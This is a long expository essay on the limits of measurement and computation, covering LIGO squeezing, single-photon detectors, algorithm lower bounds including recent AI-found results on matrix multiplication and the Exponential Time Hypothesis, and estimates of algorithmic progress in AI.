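LIGO's two detectors, at Livingston and Hanford in the United States, measure gravitational waves with interferometers whose arms are 4 kilometres long. A passing wave slightly changes the difference in length between the arms. A stronger laser reduces the shot noise, but its photons also push the mirrors about more. For mirrors of mass m and arms of length L, the best compromise at a frequency f leaves a noise of

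h = √(8ħ/m)/(2πfL).

With 40-kilogram mirrors, LIGO has a standard quantum limit at 100 hertz of 1.8 × 10^-24 per square root of a hertz of bandwidth, measured as the change in arm length divided by the arm length. In one hertz of bandwidth, this corresponds to a movement of about 7 × 10^-21 metres, less than a hundred-thousandth of the width of a proton.

The limit assumes that the shot noise and the pushes on the mirrors are unrelated, but squeezed light can link them. Correlations between its photons reduce the noise in one property of the light and increase it in another. LIGO needs to reduce shot noise at high frequencies and the pushes on the mirrors at low ones, so it first reflects the squeezed light from a 300-metre cavity between two mirrors. The cavity changes which property is squeezed according to frequency.

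In 2024, Jia, Xu and colleagues reported in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector* that squeezing lowered the quantum noise at Livingston below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz. The largest reduction was 3 decibels (29% in amplitude), near 50 hertz. At kilohertz frequencies, squeezing improved the sensitivity by 5.6 decibels, nearly halving the noise amplitude. Without squeezing, the same reduction in shot noise would take 3.6 times as much laser power.

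Jia and colleagues had to infer the quantum noise at low frequencies, because noise from other sources was about twice as large there. They measured the total noise without squeezing, subtracted a model of the quantum noise to estimate the other noise, and then subtracted that estimate from measurements with squeezing. They constrained the model by fitting it to data from 11 squeezing settings. The inferred quantum noise fell below the limit, but the detector's total noise did not.

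An earlier experiment had beaten the limit between 30 and 50 hertz without the cavity, but it increased quantum noise at all other frequencies. The new cavity's design assumed that the two kinds of quantum noise would be equal at 59 hertz, but they were equal at 37 hertz, so the squeezing helped less than it could have between 20 and 200 hertz.

In a simple model, light loss limits further progress because squeezing cannot reduce the noise power below the fraction of light lost. An improvement of 5.6 decibels leaves 28% of the noise power, so the loss can be no more than 28%. Reaching 10 decibels would require a loss below 10%.

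GEO 600, a German detector, was close to this limit more than a decade ago, when it lost 38% of its light. The formulas in Demkowicz-Dobrzański, Banaszek and Schnabel's *Fundamental quantum interferometry bound for the squeezed-light-enhanced gravitational-wave detector GEO 600* (2013) imply that its squeezed light reduced quantum noise by a factor of 1.50, and that no other state of light could have reduced it by more than a factor of 1.62. More elaborate entangled states would therefore help much less than better optics.

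LIGO also has to maintain the squeezing for months. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports that squeezing rose from 2–3 decibels in the third observing run to 5.8 at Livingston and 4.6 at Hanford in the first part of the fourth. But *LIGO Detector Characterization* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hanford reached at least 4.5 decibels for only 4% of its observing time in that part. The share had risen to 27% by the last part of the run, which ended in November 2025.

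### Superconducting detectors and amplifiers

Superconducting nanowires are the best detectors for timing single photons. A photon briefly destroys the superconductivity in part of a thin wire carrying a current, and this produces a voltage pulse. *Detecting Infrared Single Photons with Near-Unity System Detection Efficiency* (2020) reports a timing jitter of 15 to 26 picoseconds and efficiencies of 94% to 99.5% (with an uncertainty of about two percentage points), so there is almost no room left to improve the efficiency.

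Timing has more room for improvement. *Modeling electrothermal feedback of superconducting nanowire single photon detectors in SPICE* (2025) cites a detector with a jitter below 3 picoseconds, about 2,000 times the quantum speed limit for a system with the energy of one infrared photon. However, the review *Low-dimensional platforms for single photon detection* (2026) notes that the devices with the lowest jitter are too small to collect light efficiently. In lidar, which measures distance by timing a reflected light pulse, reducing jitter from 20 to 3 picoseconds reduces the distance uncertainty from 3 to 0.45 millimetres.

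A nanowire also has to cool down before it can detect another photon. Craiciu, Korzh and colleagues (2022), in *High-speed detection of 1550 nm single photons with superconducting nanowire detectors*, combined 32 wires to count 1.5 billion photons per second, or about 47 million per wire. At that rate, the detector's efficiency was half its normal value of up to 78%. High rates also make timing worse, because a new pulse can begin before the voltage has settled. *Timing Jitter Induced by Stochastic Baseline Fluctuations* (2026) reports a jitter of 15.4 picoseconds for one detector at only 100,000 counts per second.

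Until recently, nobody had shown that a nanowire detector could perform as well as theory predicts. In *Reaching the intrinsic performance limits of superconducting nanowire single-photon detectors*, Parzuchowski, Mueller and colleagues (2026) placed superconducting strips on either side of a detector to redistribute the current across its width. This cut the rate of false counts by a factor of 10 billion, after which only the quality of the material limited performance. The method worked for detectors up to 0.1 millimetres wide, which suggests that larger detectors need not perform much worse.

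Microwave photons have far less energy, so receivers usually amplify the signal before measuring it. An amplifier that strengthens every part of a wave equally must add noise equivalent to at least half a photon (hf/2), which is 2 × 10^-24 joules at 6 gigahertz. Superconducting amplifiers that read out quantum computers work near this limit. They would be of little use with a source at room temperature, where the surroundings already contribute noise equivalent to about 1,000 photons at that frequency.

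### The delay of a camera on a vehicle

Suppose a car carrying the f/2 camera described above travels at 30 metres per second. The camera's sensor has 2,160 rows of pixels and takes 5 microseconds to read each one, or 11 milliseconds for the whole image. Software then takes 40 milliseconds to find the objects in it.

At night, a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 requires a 430-millisecond exposure, which is too long because the car would travel 13 metres in that time. A 20-millisecond exposure under street lighting collects about 74 photons per pixel and gives a ratio of about 8.6, which may be enough to detect a large object.

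| Stage | Overcast day | Street lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.4 ms | 20 ms |
| Readout | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Processing | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Total | 51 ms | 71 ms |
| Distance the car travels | 1.5 m | 2.1 m |

Processing takes more than half of the total in both cases. Exposure would take most of the time only if the software needed a clean image in the dark. An event may also start between frames, which can add a delay of up to 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second.

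Each pixel in an event camera independently reports changes in brightness, usually within a millisecond, without waiting for the next frame. *Recurrent Vision Transformers for Object Detection with Event Cameras* (2022) noted that earlier object-detection software took more than 40 milliseconds, which wasted most of this advantage. Modern event-camera detectors still need tens of milliseconds, according to *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026).

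Simpler tasks can be much faster. *Egocentric Event-Based Vision for Ping Pong Ball Trajectory Prediction* (2025) cites a drone that collected events for 10 milliseconds, then needed 3.56 milliseconds of computation to start avoiding an obstacle. Gathering the signal therefore took longer than processing it.

Software can also compensate for its own delay. Sen and colleagues trained a detector to predict where objects will be when its answer is ready, instead of where they were when the camera captured the image. This added 0.84 milliseconds and recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to delay on driving data. Prediction cannot help with a pedestrian who steps into view while the software is still processing the previous image.

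## Why it is hard to prove how good an algorithm can get

Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform per second, but the algorithm (the step-by-step method) determines how many operations a result takes. Switching to an algorithm that needs a hundredth of the operations saves as much time as making the hardware 100 times as fast.

A researcher can show that a million steps are enough to solve a problem by presenting one method that does it. Proving that the problem needs at least a million steps is harder, because the researcher has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Such a proof is called a lower bound, and without one, nobody can say how much an algorithm could still improve. Researchers have proved strong lower bounds for only a few problems, and most of these cover only a restricted type of method.

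### Sorting

Suppose a sorting program can learn about the items in a list only by comparing two at a time. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to rearrange each of them differently. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of results. If 2^k were smaller than n!, two starting orders would give the same results. The program would then treat them alike and get at least one wrong. It follows that

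k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n.

Five items have 120 possible orders, and log₂ 120 is about 6.9, so sorting them takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case. For a million items the bound is 18.5 million. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most 18.95 million, so no other method could reduce this worst case by more than about 2.4%.

The bound doesn't apply to programs that sort without comparing items. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and then write out each mark that many times. This takes about two million steps. Radix sort extends the idea to longer numbers by sorting them one digit at a time.

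### Shortest paths

Researchers can also mistake a limit on one method for a limit on the problem. Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. It processes the points in order of distance from the start, so it also sorts them. For n points and m links, its running time grows as m + n log n, and the bound on sorting seemed to rule out anything faster.

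But the problem requires only the distances, and a program can find those without sorting the points. In *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) presented an algorithm whose time grows as m(log n)^(2/3), which is an improvement for networks with few links per point. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) gives a method for two-way links whose time grows only slightly faster than m√(log n).

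The practical gain may be small. For a million points, log₂ n is about 20 and its two-thirds power is about 7.4, so the new algorithm would be about 2.7 times faster if both methods did the same work per step. But the new algorithm is more complicated, and extra work per step could cancel that gain.

### Quantum search

Suppose one of N closed boxes contains a prize. An ordinary computer has to query about half of them on average to find it. A quantum computer can query many boxes in superposition, and Lov Grover's algorithm finds the prize with about 0.79√N queries. For a trillion boxes, that is 785,000 queries instead of 500 billion.

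No quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's. According to *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (2025), Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved this limit before Grover found the algorithm that matched it. Their proof compares a run in which every box is empty with a run in which box x holds the prize. Both runs start in the same state, and the computer can detect the prize only if they end in different states.

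Let q be the probability that a measurement just before a query in the empty run would find the computer looking in box x. The query acts differently in the two runs only on the part of the state that corresponds to box x. When the prize is there, the query reverses the sign of that part, which increases the distance between the two states by at most 2√q. The steps between queries are the same in both runs and do not change this distance.

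The probabilities for all N boxes add up to 1, so the average of √q over the boxes is at most 1/√N. After T queries, the average distance between the two states is therefore at most 2T/√N. To distinguish the runs with certainty, the states must be orthogonal, which means a distance of √2. This gives

T ≥ √(N/2) ≈ 0.71√N.

*Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) removes the remaining gap by tracking the angle between the states instead of the distance. It proves that no algorithm can use fewer queries than Grover's for a given probability of success.

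This bound also assumes that the computer can learn about the boxes only by opening them. If their contents were in numerical order, an ordinary computer could find a given number among a trillion by opening about 40 boxes, halving the range each time.

### Bounds for every possible circuit

A lower bound that holds for all methods must cover programs that use the bits of their input in any way. Researchers usually model such a program as a circuit of two-input logic gates, connected in any pattern, and count the gates.

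Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions need very large circuits. A function of 20 bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Each gate in a circuit can be described by one of 16 rules and two input sources. In a circuit of 30,000 gates, this takes about 34 bits per gate, or 1.01 million bits in total. There are therefore at most about 2^1,010,000 circuits of this size, far fewer than the number of functions, so nearly all functions of 20 bits need more than 30,000 gates. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) gives the general figure as about 2^n/n gates for functions of n bits.

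Shannon's argument does not identify any of these difficult functions. For specific functions that can be computed efficiently, the proven lower bounds are tiny. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the circuit needs at least n − 1 gates, because each gate combines two signals into one. Researchers improve on this with gate elimination, in which they fix one input bit at 0 or 1, making some gates unnecessary. If they can show that some choice always removes at least three gates, they can repeat the step for the remaining inputs and get a bound of about 3n.

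Norbert Blum proved a bound of 3n in 1984, which stood for more than 30 years. Li and Yang reached 3.1n in 2022. Mishra and Santhanam improved on that in 2026, but two papers from November 2026 give different figures for their result. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) gives 4n, while *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.5n. For a 20-bit input, even 4n is only 80 gates. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension*, gate elimination cannot reach 5n.

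The gap between what researchers expect and what they can prove is especially wide for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Most computer scientists expect the number of gates a circuit needs for this to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. Yianni and Allahyar could prove only that, for one way of writing the clauses in binary, large inputs need at least about 2.43 gates per bit. The previous bound for that encoding was n − 1 gates for an input of n bits.

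A much stronger bound may exist for checking whether a list contains duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it as an intermediate step in an OpenAI preprint of November 2026. Under this bound, the check would require at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n. As of December 2026, nobody had peer-reviewed the proof.

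### Why familiar proof techniques fail

The best-known open question about lower bounds is whether P equals NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Researchers have found three barriers that rule out large families of possible proofs.

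Many proofs that treat programs as black boxes still work if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers a certain type of question in one step. Proofs that still work with any oracle are said to relativise. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A relativising proof cannot settle whether P equals NP, because either answer would contradict one of these results.

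Algebrisation extends this barrier to newer techniques. In the 1990s, researchers found proofs that avoid relativisation by replacing logical formulas with polynomials, which can be evaluated at values other than 0 and 1. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008) also gave programs access to polynomial versions of the oracles. The newer techniques still worked in that setting, but whether P equalled NP depended on the oracle, so those techniques alone cannot settle the question.

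In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich described the natural-proofs barrier, which limits an obvious way to prove that a function needs a large circuit. The method is to find a property that the function has but no function with a small circuit has. Such a proof is "natural" if many random functions also have the property and a computer can test for it efficiently from a function's table of answers. But that test would distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, which have small circuits but look random. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that 3-SAT needs circuits larger than every fixed power of n.

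### Assumed limits

Because proofs of lower bounds are rare, researchers often assume one lower bound and derive others from it. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time that grows at least as fast as c^n for some constant c above 1. Hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms.

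In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, both found by AI models, that would disprove the hypothesis. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) dates the preprints to 17 and 26 October. Chukhin and colleagues give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n/√log n)) when the number of clauses is proportional to n. If the unspecified constant factor hidden by the "O" were 1, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 224,000, and the algorithm would still take far too long to run on any computer.

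OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, software that verifies each step of a formal proof. In October, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams would lead an independent review, but that no outsider had yet validated the result. By November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) were already treating the Exponential Time Hypothesis as false. Their paper, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, proposes replacing it with a weaker assumption that rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). It shows that the usual way of deriving lower bounds still works, with somewhat weaker conclusions.

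Chukhin and colleagues report that the faster algorithm, combined with earlier theorems linking such algorithms to lower bounds, implies that some problem in E^NP needs at least on the order of n√(log n) gates. E^NP is a class that allows exponential time and an oracle for NP problems. Until then, nobody had proved a bound higher than a constant multiple of n, even for that much larger class.

### Matrix multiplication

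The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices uses n³ multiplications, but faster methods exist. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can divide each large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and multiply the blocks themselves the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. Hong and Kung's limit on memory transfers does not cover Strassen's method, because the limit assumes the standard method.

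Researchers have since lowered the exponent much further, to 2.371339 in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) and then to 2.371177 in a larger numerical search based on that paper's method. All the records of the previous 38 years came from applying one technique, the laser method, to one particular starting structure. Alman and colleagues cite a proof that this combination cannot give an exponent below 2.3078.

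In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, using a different approach based on multiplying polynomials. Other researchers soon confirmed the bound with their own proofs. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended it from complex numbers to every number system that allows division, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm.

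The table shows how many times less work each exponent implies than n³, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | Origin | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.807 | Strassen | 3.8 | 14 |
| 2.371 | Laser method | 77 | 5,900 |
| 2.25 | OpenAI | 180 | 32,000 |
| 2 | Size of the answer | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

#### Why the best exponents do not help in practice

Constant factors can cancel most of these savings. Strassen's original method needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks at each level. For n = 1,024, dividing all the way down to single numbers takes 1.97 billion operations, only 8% fewer than the standard method's 2.15 billion. Stopping at blocks 16 numbers wide and multiplying those in the standard way saves 48%.

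Methods with lower exponents have far larger constants, because their savings appear only after the program combines an enormous number of blocks. If such a method took a million times n^2.371 operations, it would beat n³ only for matrices more than 3.5 billion numbers wide. Storing one such matrix at 16 bits per number would fill the memory of about 84 million Rubin GPUs. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's original proof of the 9/4 bound gives no matrix size at which its approach would be competitive.

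#### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

Improvements for small matrices are more likely to be useful. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the resulting exponent as about 2.792. For n = 1,024, applying the 48-multiplication method recursively takes 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

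Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needed only 46 multiplications, but it assumed that a × b equals b × a. This is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so a program cannot apply his method to blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does not have this restriction.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the new method's need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the number of other operations, such as additions, to 204. With further changes, the method's leading constant falls to about 5.7, compared with 7 for Strassen's original method, but the paper does not report any measured gain in speed.

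Nobody has proved how few multiplications are needed to multiply even two 3 × 3 matrices. The standard method uses 27, and a known alternative uses 23.

#### A claimed lower bound

Until late 2026, the only proven lower bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers conjectured that algorithms could get arbitrarily close to this bound. In a November 2026 preprint, OpenAI claims that they cannot. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the preprint states that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 2.8 million for n = 1,000.

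The proof begins with circuits that check lists for duplicates by sorting them and comparing neighbouring items. The argument is that if the exponent were below 9/4, matrix multiplication could be used to compress many of these circuits into one. That circuit would be smaller than a lower bound on checking for duplicates allows, so the exponent cannot be below 9/4.

The lower bound is much less secure than the upper bound. OpenAI's Lean proof covers only methods that don't use division, and no independent review had been announced when the preprint appeared. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which would contradict OpenAI's lower bound. If OpenAI is right, the upper and lower bounds match, and future algorithms can reduce only constant and slowly growing factors.

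### Problems with no best algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest algorithm. In one example, for any program that takes 2^t steps, there is another that takes at most t on all but a finite number of inputs. There is a still faster program than that one, and so on without end.

Blum's problem is artificial and has no use outside the proof. His construction goes through all possible programs and chooses the answers so that every program that runs too fast gets at least one wrong. The speedup could also fail on every input small enough to use in practice, and the theorem gives no general way to find the faster program.

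A much weaker version of this occurs in matrix multiplication. The explicit algorithms in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, but each closer one starts from a more complicated set of block products.

### Learning tasks

Sorting and matrix multiplication have exactly one correct answer for each input. For a task such as writing a helpful reply or recognising a pedestrian, nobody has a complete definition of a correct answer, so researchers cannot state a lower bound to prove. They can define a narrower goal, such as a certain score on a fixed test, but a program might reach that score in a way that has little to do with the original task.

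Even an obvious lower bound can disappear when an approximate answer is acceptable. A program has to read every bit to count the 1s in a list of a billion bits exactly, but it can estimate the share of 1s to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, by reading only about 10,000 randomly chosen bits. Neural networks rarely need exact matrix products, so a proof that exact multiplication takes many operations would not set a minimum number of operations for learning.

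Some limits remain, but they are usually far below what current methods use. A program has to read whatever data it uses, which takes at least one operation per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, almost 12 orders of magnitude more. A program also cannot learn facts it has no information about. A million random seven-digit telephone numbers contain about 23 million bits, so no learning method can reproduce them all from fewer bits of data.

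Some prediction error is also unavoidable. If a text could continue with either of two equally likely words, no model can guess the next word correctly more than half the time. More generally, the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next token cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Entropy limits how accurate a model can become, but it does not set a minimum for the computation needed to reach that accuracy.

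## Why algorithmic progress is harder to forecast than hardware progress

Researchers can prove so few lower bounds that forecasts of algorithmic progress have to rely mainly on past improvements. Most hardware forecasts do too, but hardware has usually improved in small, frequent steps, while the best known algorithm for a problem may stay the same for decades before someone finds one that is a million times faster.

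### How well hardware trends have held

The number of transistors on a chip grew from 2,300 in the early 1970s to about 200 billion in a modern GPU, according to *Neuromorphic engineering*. That is 26 doublings in a little over 50 years, or about one every two years, as Moore's law predicts.

Energy efficiency has been less steady. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards. Extending the older trend from 2000 would have predicted a 100-fold gain by 2010, but the newer rate gives only a 13-fold gain. *CLEAR* finds that three common measures of computer progress also follow their early trends for a limited period and then depart from them.

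*How predictable is technological progress* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested trend extrapolation on cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. It took the average yearly change in cost over five years, extended it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with actual costs. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. If the trend comes from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly

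K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a shock. The first term grows because shocks accumulate, and the second because any error in the estimated trend is repeated every year. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts, because unusually good years tend to follow one another. After Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the formula matched the growth of the errors over almost the whole 20 years.

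The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year in their data. The corrected formula, applied to all 37 yearly changes, gives a ten-year forecast of a 150-fold fall, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 50-fold and 470-fold. The range is wide, but the forecaster knows roughly how wide it should be.

The test somewhat favoured the method, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster would not have known in advance which ones to drop. Even for the remaining technologies, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly.

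Another method, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that its forecasts usually missed in the same direction as those based on time alone, and by a similar amount.

Experts have made larger mistakes when they assumed that engineers would solve a particular problem in time, as when the chip industry forecast 10-gigahertz processors. Markov gives another example, a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast 50 working qubits by 2012. He attributes such optimism to counting on solutions that didn't exist yet and overlooking important limits.

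### The record of 113 algorithm families

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors in many areas. Its evidence came from one kind of problem, solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) looked for a more representative sample.

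"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) identifies 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks in 11 areas of computer science and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting by comparison. The paper counts a new method as an improvement only if it reduces how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the input size n. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

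One of these problems is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list of n positive and negative numbers. The obvious method, from 1977, takes about n³ steps. Within two years, researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. It needs only one pass through the list, because the best run ending at each number either extends the best run ending at the previous number or starts at that number.

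For a million numbers, the four methods together gave a trillionfold improvement. That averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019, but all of it came in the first five years. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because a program has to read all n numbers.

Sherry and Thompson calculated such averages for 110 families and compared them with the performance of processors on a standard test.

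| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Gains from better algorithms grow with input size, because reducing the number of steps from n² to n saves a factor of n. The median algorithm family's gains exceed those from hardware only at an input size of about a trillion.

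Rates of improvement varied widely around these medians. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new method made the number of steps grow as a fixed power of n instead of exponentially. One problem, arranging a search tree so that lookups take as few steps as possible, went from exponential to n³ and then to n log n in 1971 alone.

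An algorithm family with no recent improvement may have reached its limit, or researchers may have neglected it, and nobody can tell which without a lower bound. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. They suggest that some algorithms were already optimal, that the easier discoveries had been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

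Past frequencies still allow a rough forecast. An algorithm that takes n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of improving to n². If that rate continues, the chance within ten years is about one in seven. For an input of a million items, this means a one-in-seven chance of a millionfold gain and a six-in-seven chance of ten years without that gain, so an average of the two would not describe either outcome.

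Large gains can come even in problems that researchers have studied for decades. The maximum-flow problem, which asks how much a network of limited links can carry from one point to another, dates from work on rail transport in the 1950s. In 2010, MIT News reported a method that could be hundreds of times faster than its predecessor on a network the size of the internet. In 2022, another team found what Communications of the ACM calls a groundbreaking algorithm for the same problem. One discovery can also make others more likely. The computer scientist John Hopcroft expected the 2010 technique to lead to results on other problems within four or five years.

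The study ignores constant factors, so it could miss extra work that newer methods require. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps in 65% of algorithm families, and there the constant factors made almost no difference, although fast matrix multiplication is a known exception. A more serious limitation for AI is that the study includes only exact methods with guaranteed answers, which excludes neural network training.

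### Better code and better algorithms

A program can also become faster without a better algorithm. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A simple program in Python, a language designed for ease of use, took about seven hours. After a series of changes, the same calculation took 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster.

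Rewriting the program in C, a language closer to the machine's instructions, made it 47 times as fast. Dividing the work among the processor's 18 cores and reordering it to use the caches better gave another factor of 143. Using instructions that process several numbers at once gave the remaining factor of 9.

None of these changes reduced the amount of arithmetic. As Gu points out in *Algorithm Engineering*, the standard method takes 2n³ operations, which is 2^37, or about 137 billion, for matrices of this size. The final program performed about 335 billion per second, roughly 40% of the processor's peak. Better code could therefore make it at most 2.5 times faster.

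A better algorithm would have helped much less in this case. Strassen's method, applied until the blocks are 16 numbers wide, needs about 60% fewer operations than the standard method, a factor of 2.5. But its advantage grows with matrix size, while the gain from better code is limited by the processor's peak rate.

Inefficient code is common because faster chips used to compensate for it. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a program built from 20 layers of reused code, each 80% as efficient as purpose-written code, which makes the whole program nearly 90 times slower than necessary. Removing the layers can bring large gains at first, but later gains take more work. Leiserson and colleagues expect improvements in software and algorithms to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", unlike the regular gains that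 came from smaller transistors.

### Measuring algorithmic progress in AI

AI researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. A new method that reaches that level with a tenth of the FLOP is ten times as efficient.

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new models to the same score and compare how much computation they need. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

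Repeating old training runs is expensive for large language models, so researchers rely mostly on published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses more than 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It fits a formula in which performance depends on model size, the amount of training data and the year, and it estimates algorithmic progress as the effect of the year when size and data are held constant. By this estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of about 3 times a year (95% range 1.8 to 5.3).

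Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. That same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for matching the performance of the best models from some earlier date.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
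|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 240 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 6 | 7,800 |
| Epoch AI, range | 1 to 50 | 1 to 310 million |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 | 1 million to 780 million |

By comparison, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, or a factor of 5.4 over five years. Estimates of that rate also vary, but not by factors of millions.

Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Training on carefully chosen examples may improve a model's answers to difficult questions much more than its ability to predict the next word. Matching last year's best model is also easier than building it was, because a developer can now copy published methods and train on answers from stronger models, neither of which was available to the first developer. An estimate for catching up therefore does not show how quickly the best models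 will improve on a fixed amount of computation.

#### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates also treat a better algorithm as saving the same factor at every scale. Suppose instead that an old method's error falls as C^(−a), where C is the training computation, and a new method's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match the new method, the old one needs C^(b/a) units of computation, so the gain is

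C^(b/a − 1).

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.06, the gain is C^0.2. Increasing the computation a millionfold then multiplies the gain by 16, although the algorithm has not changed.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this effect is large in practice. The 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together with published results for other innovations, these experiments accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

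Most of the missing gain came from the change from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, to transformers, the type that nearly all current language models use. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computation. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to the largest models, they could explain a total gain of 6,930-fold, but that figure depends on extending their measurements far beyond the scale of their experiments.

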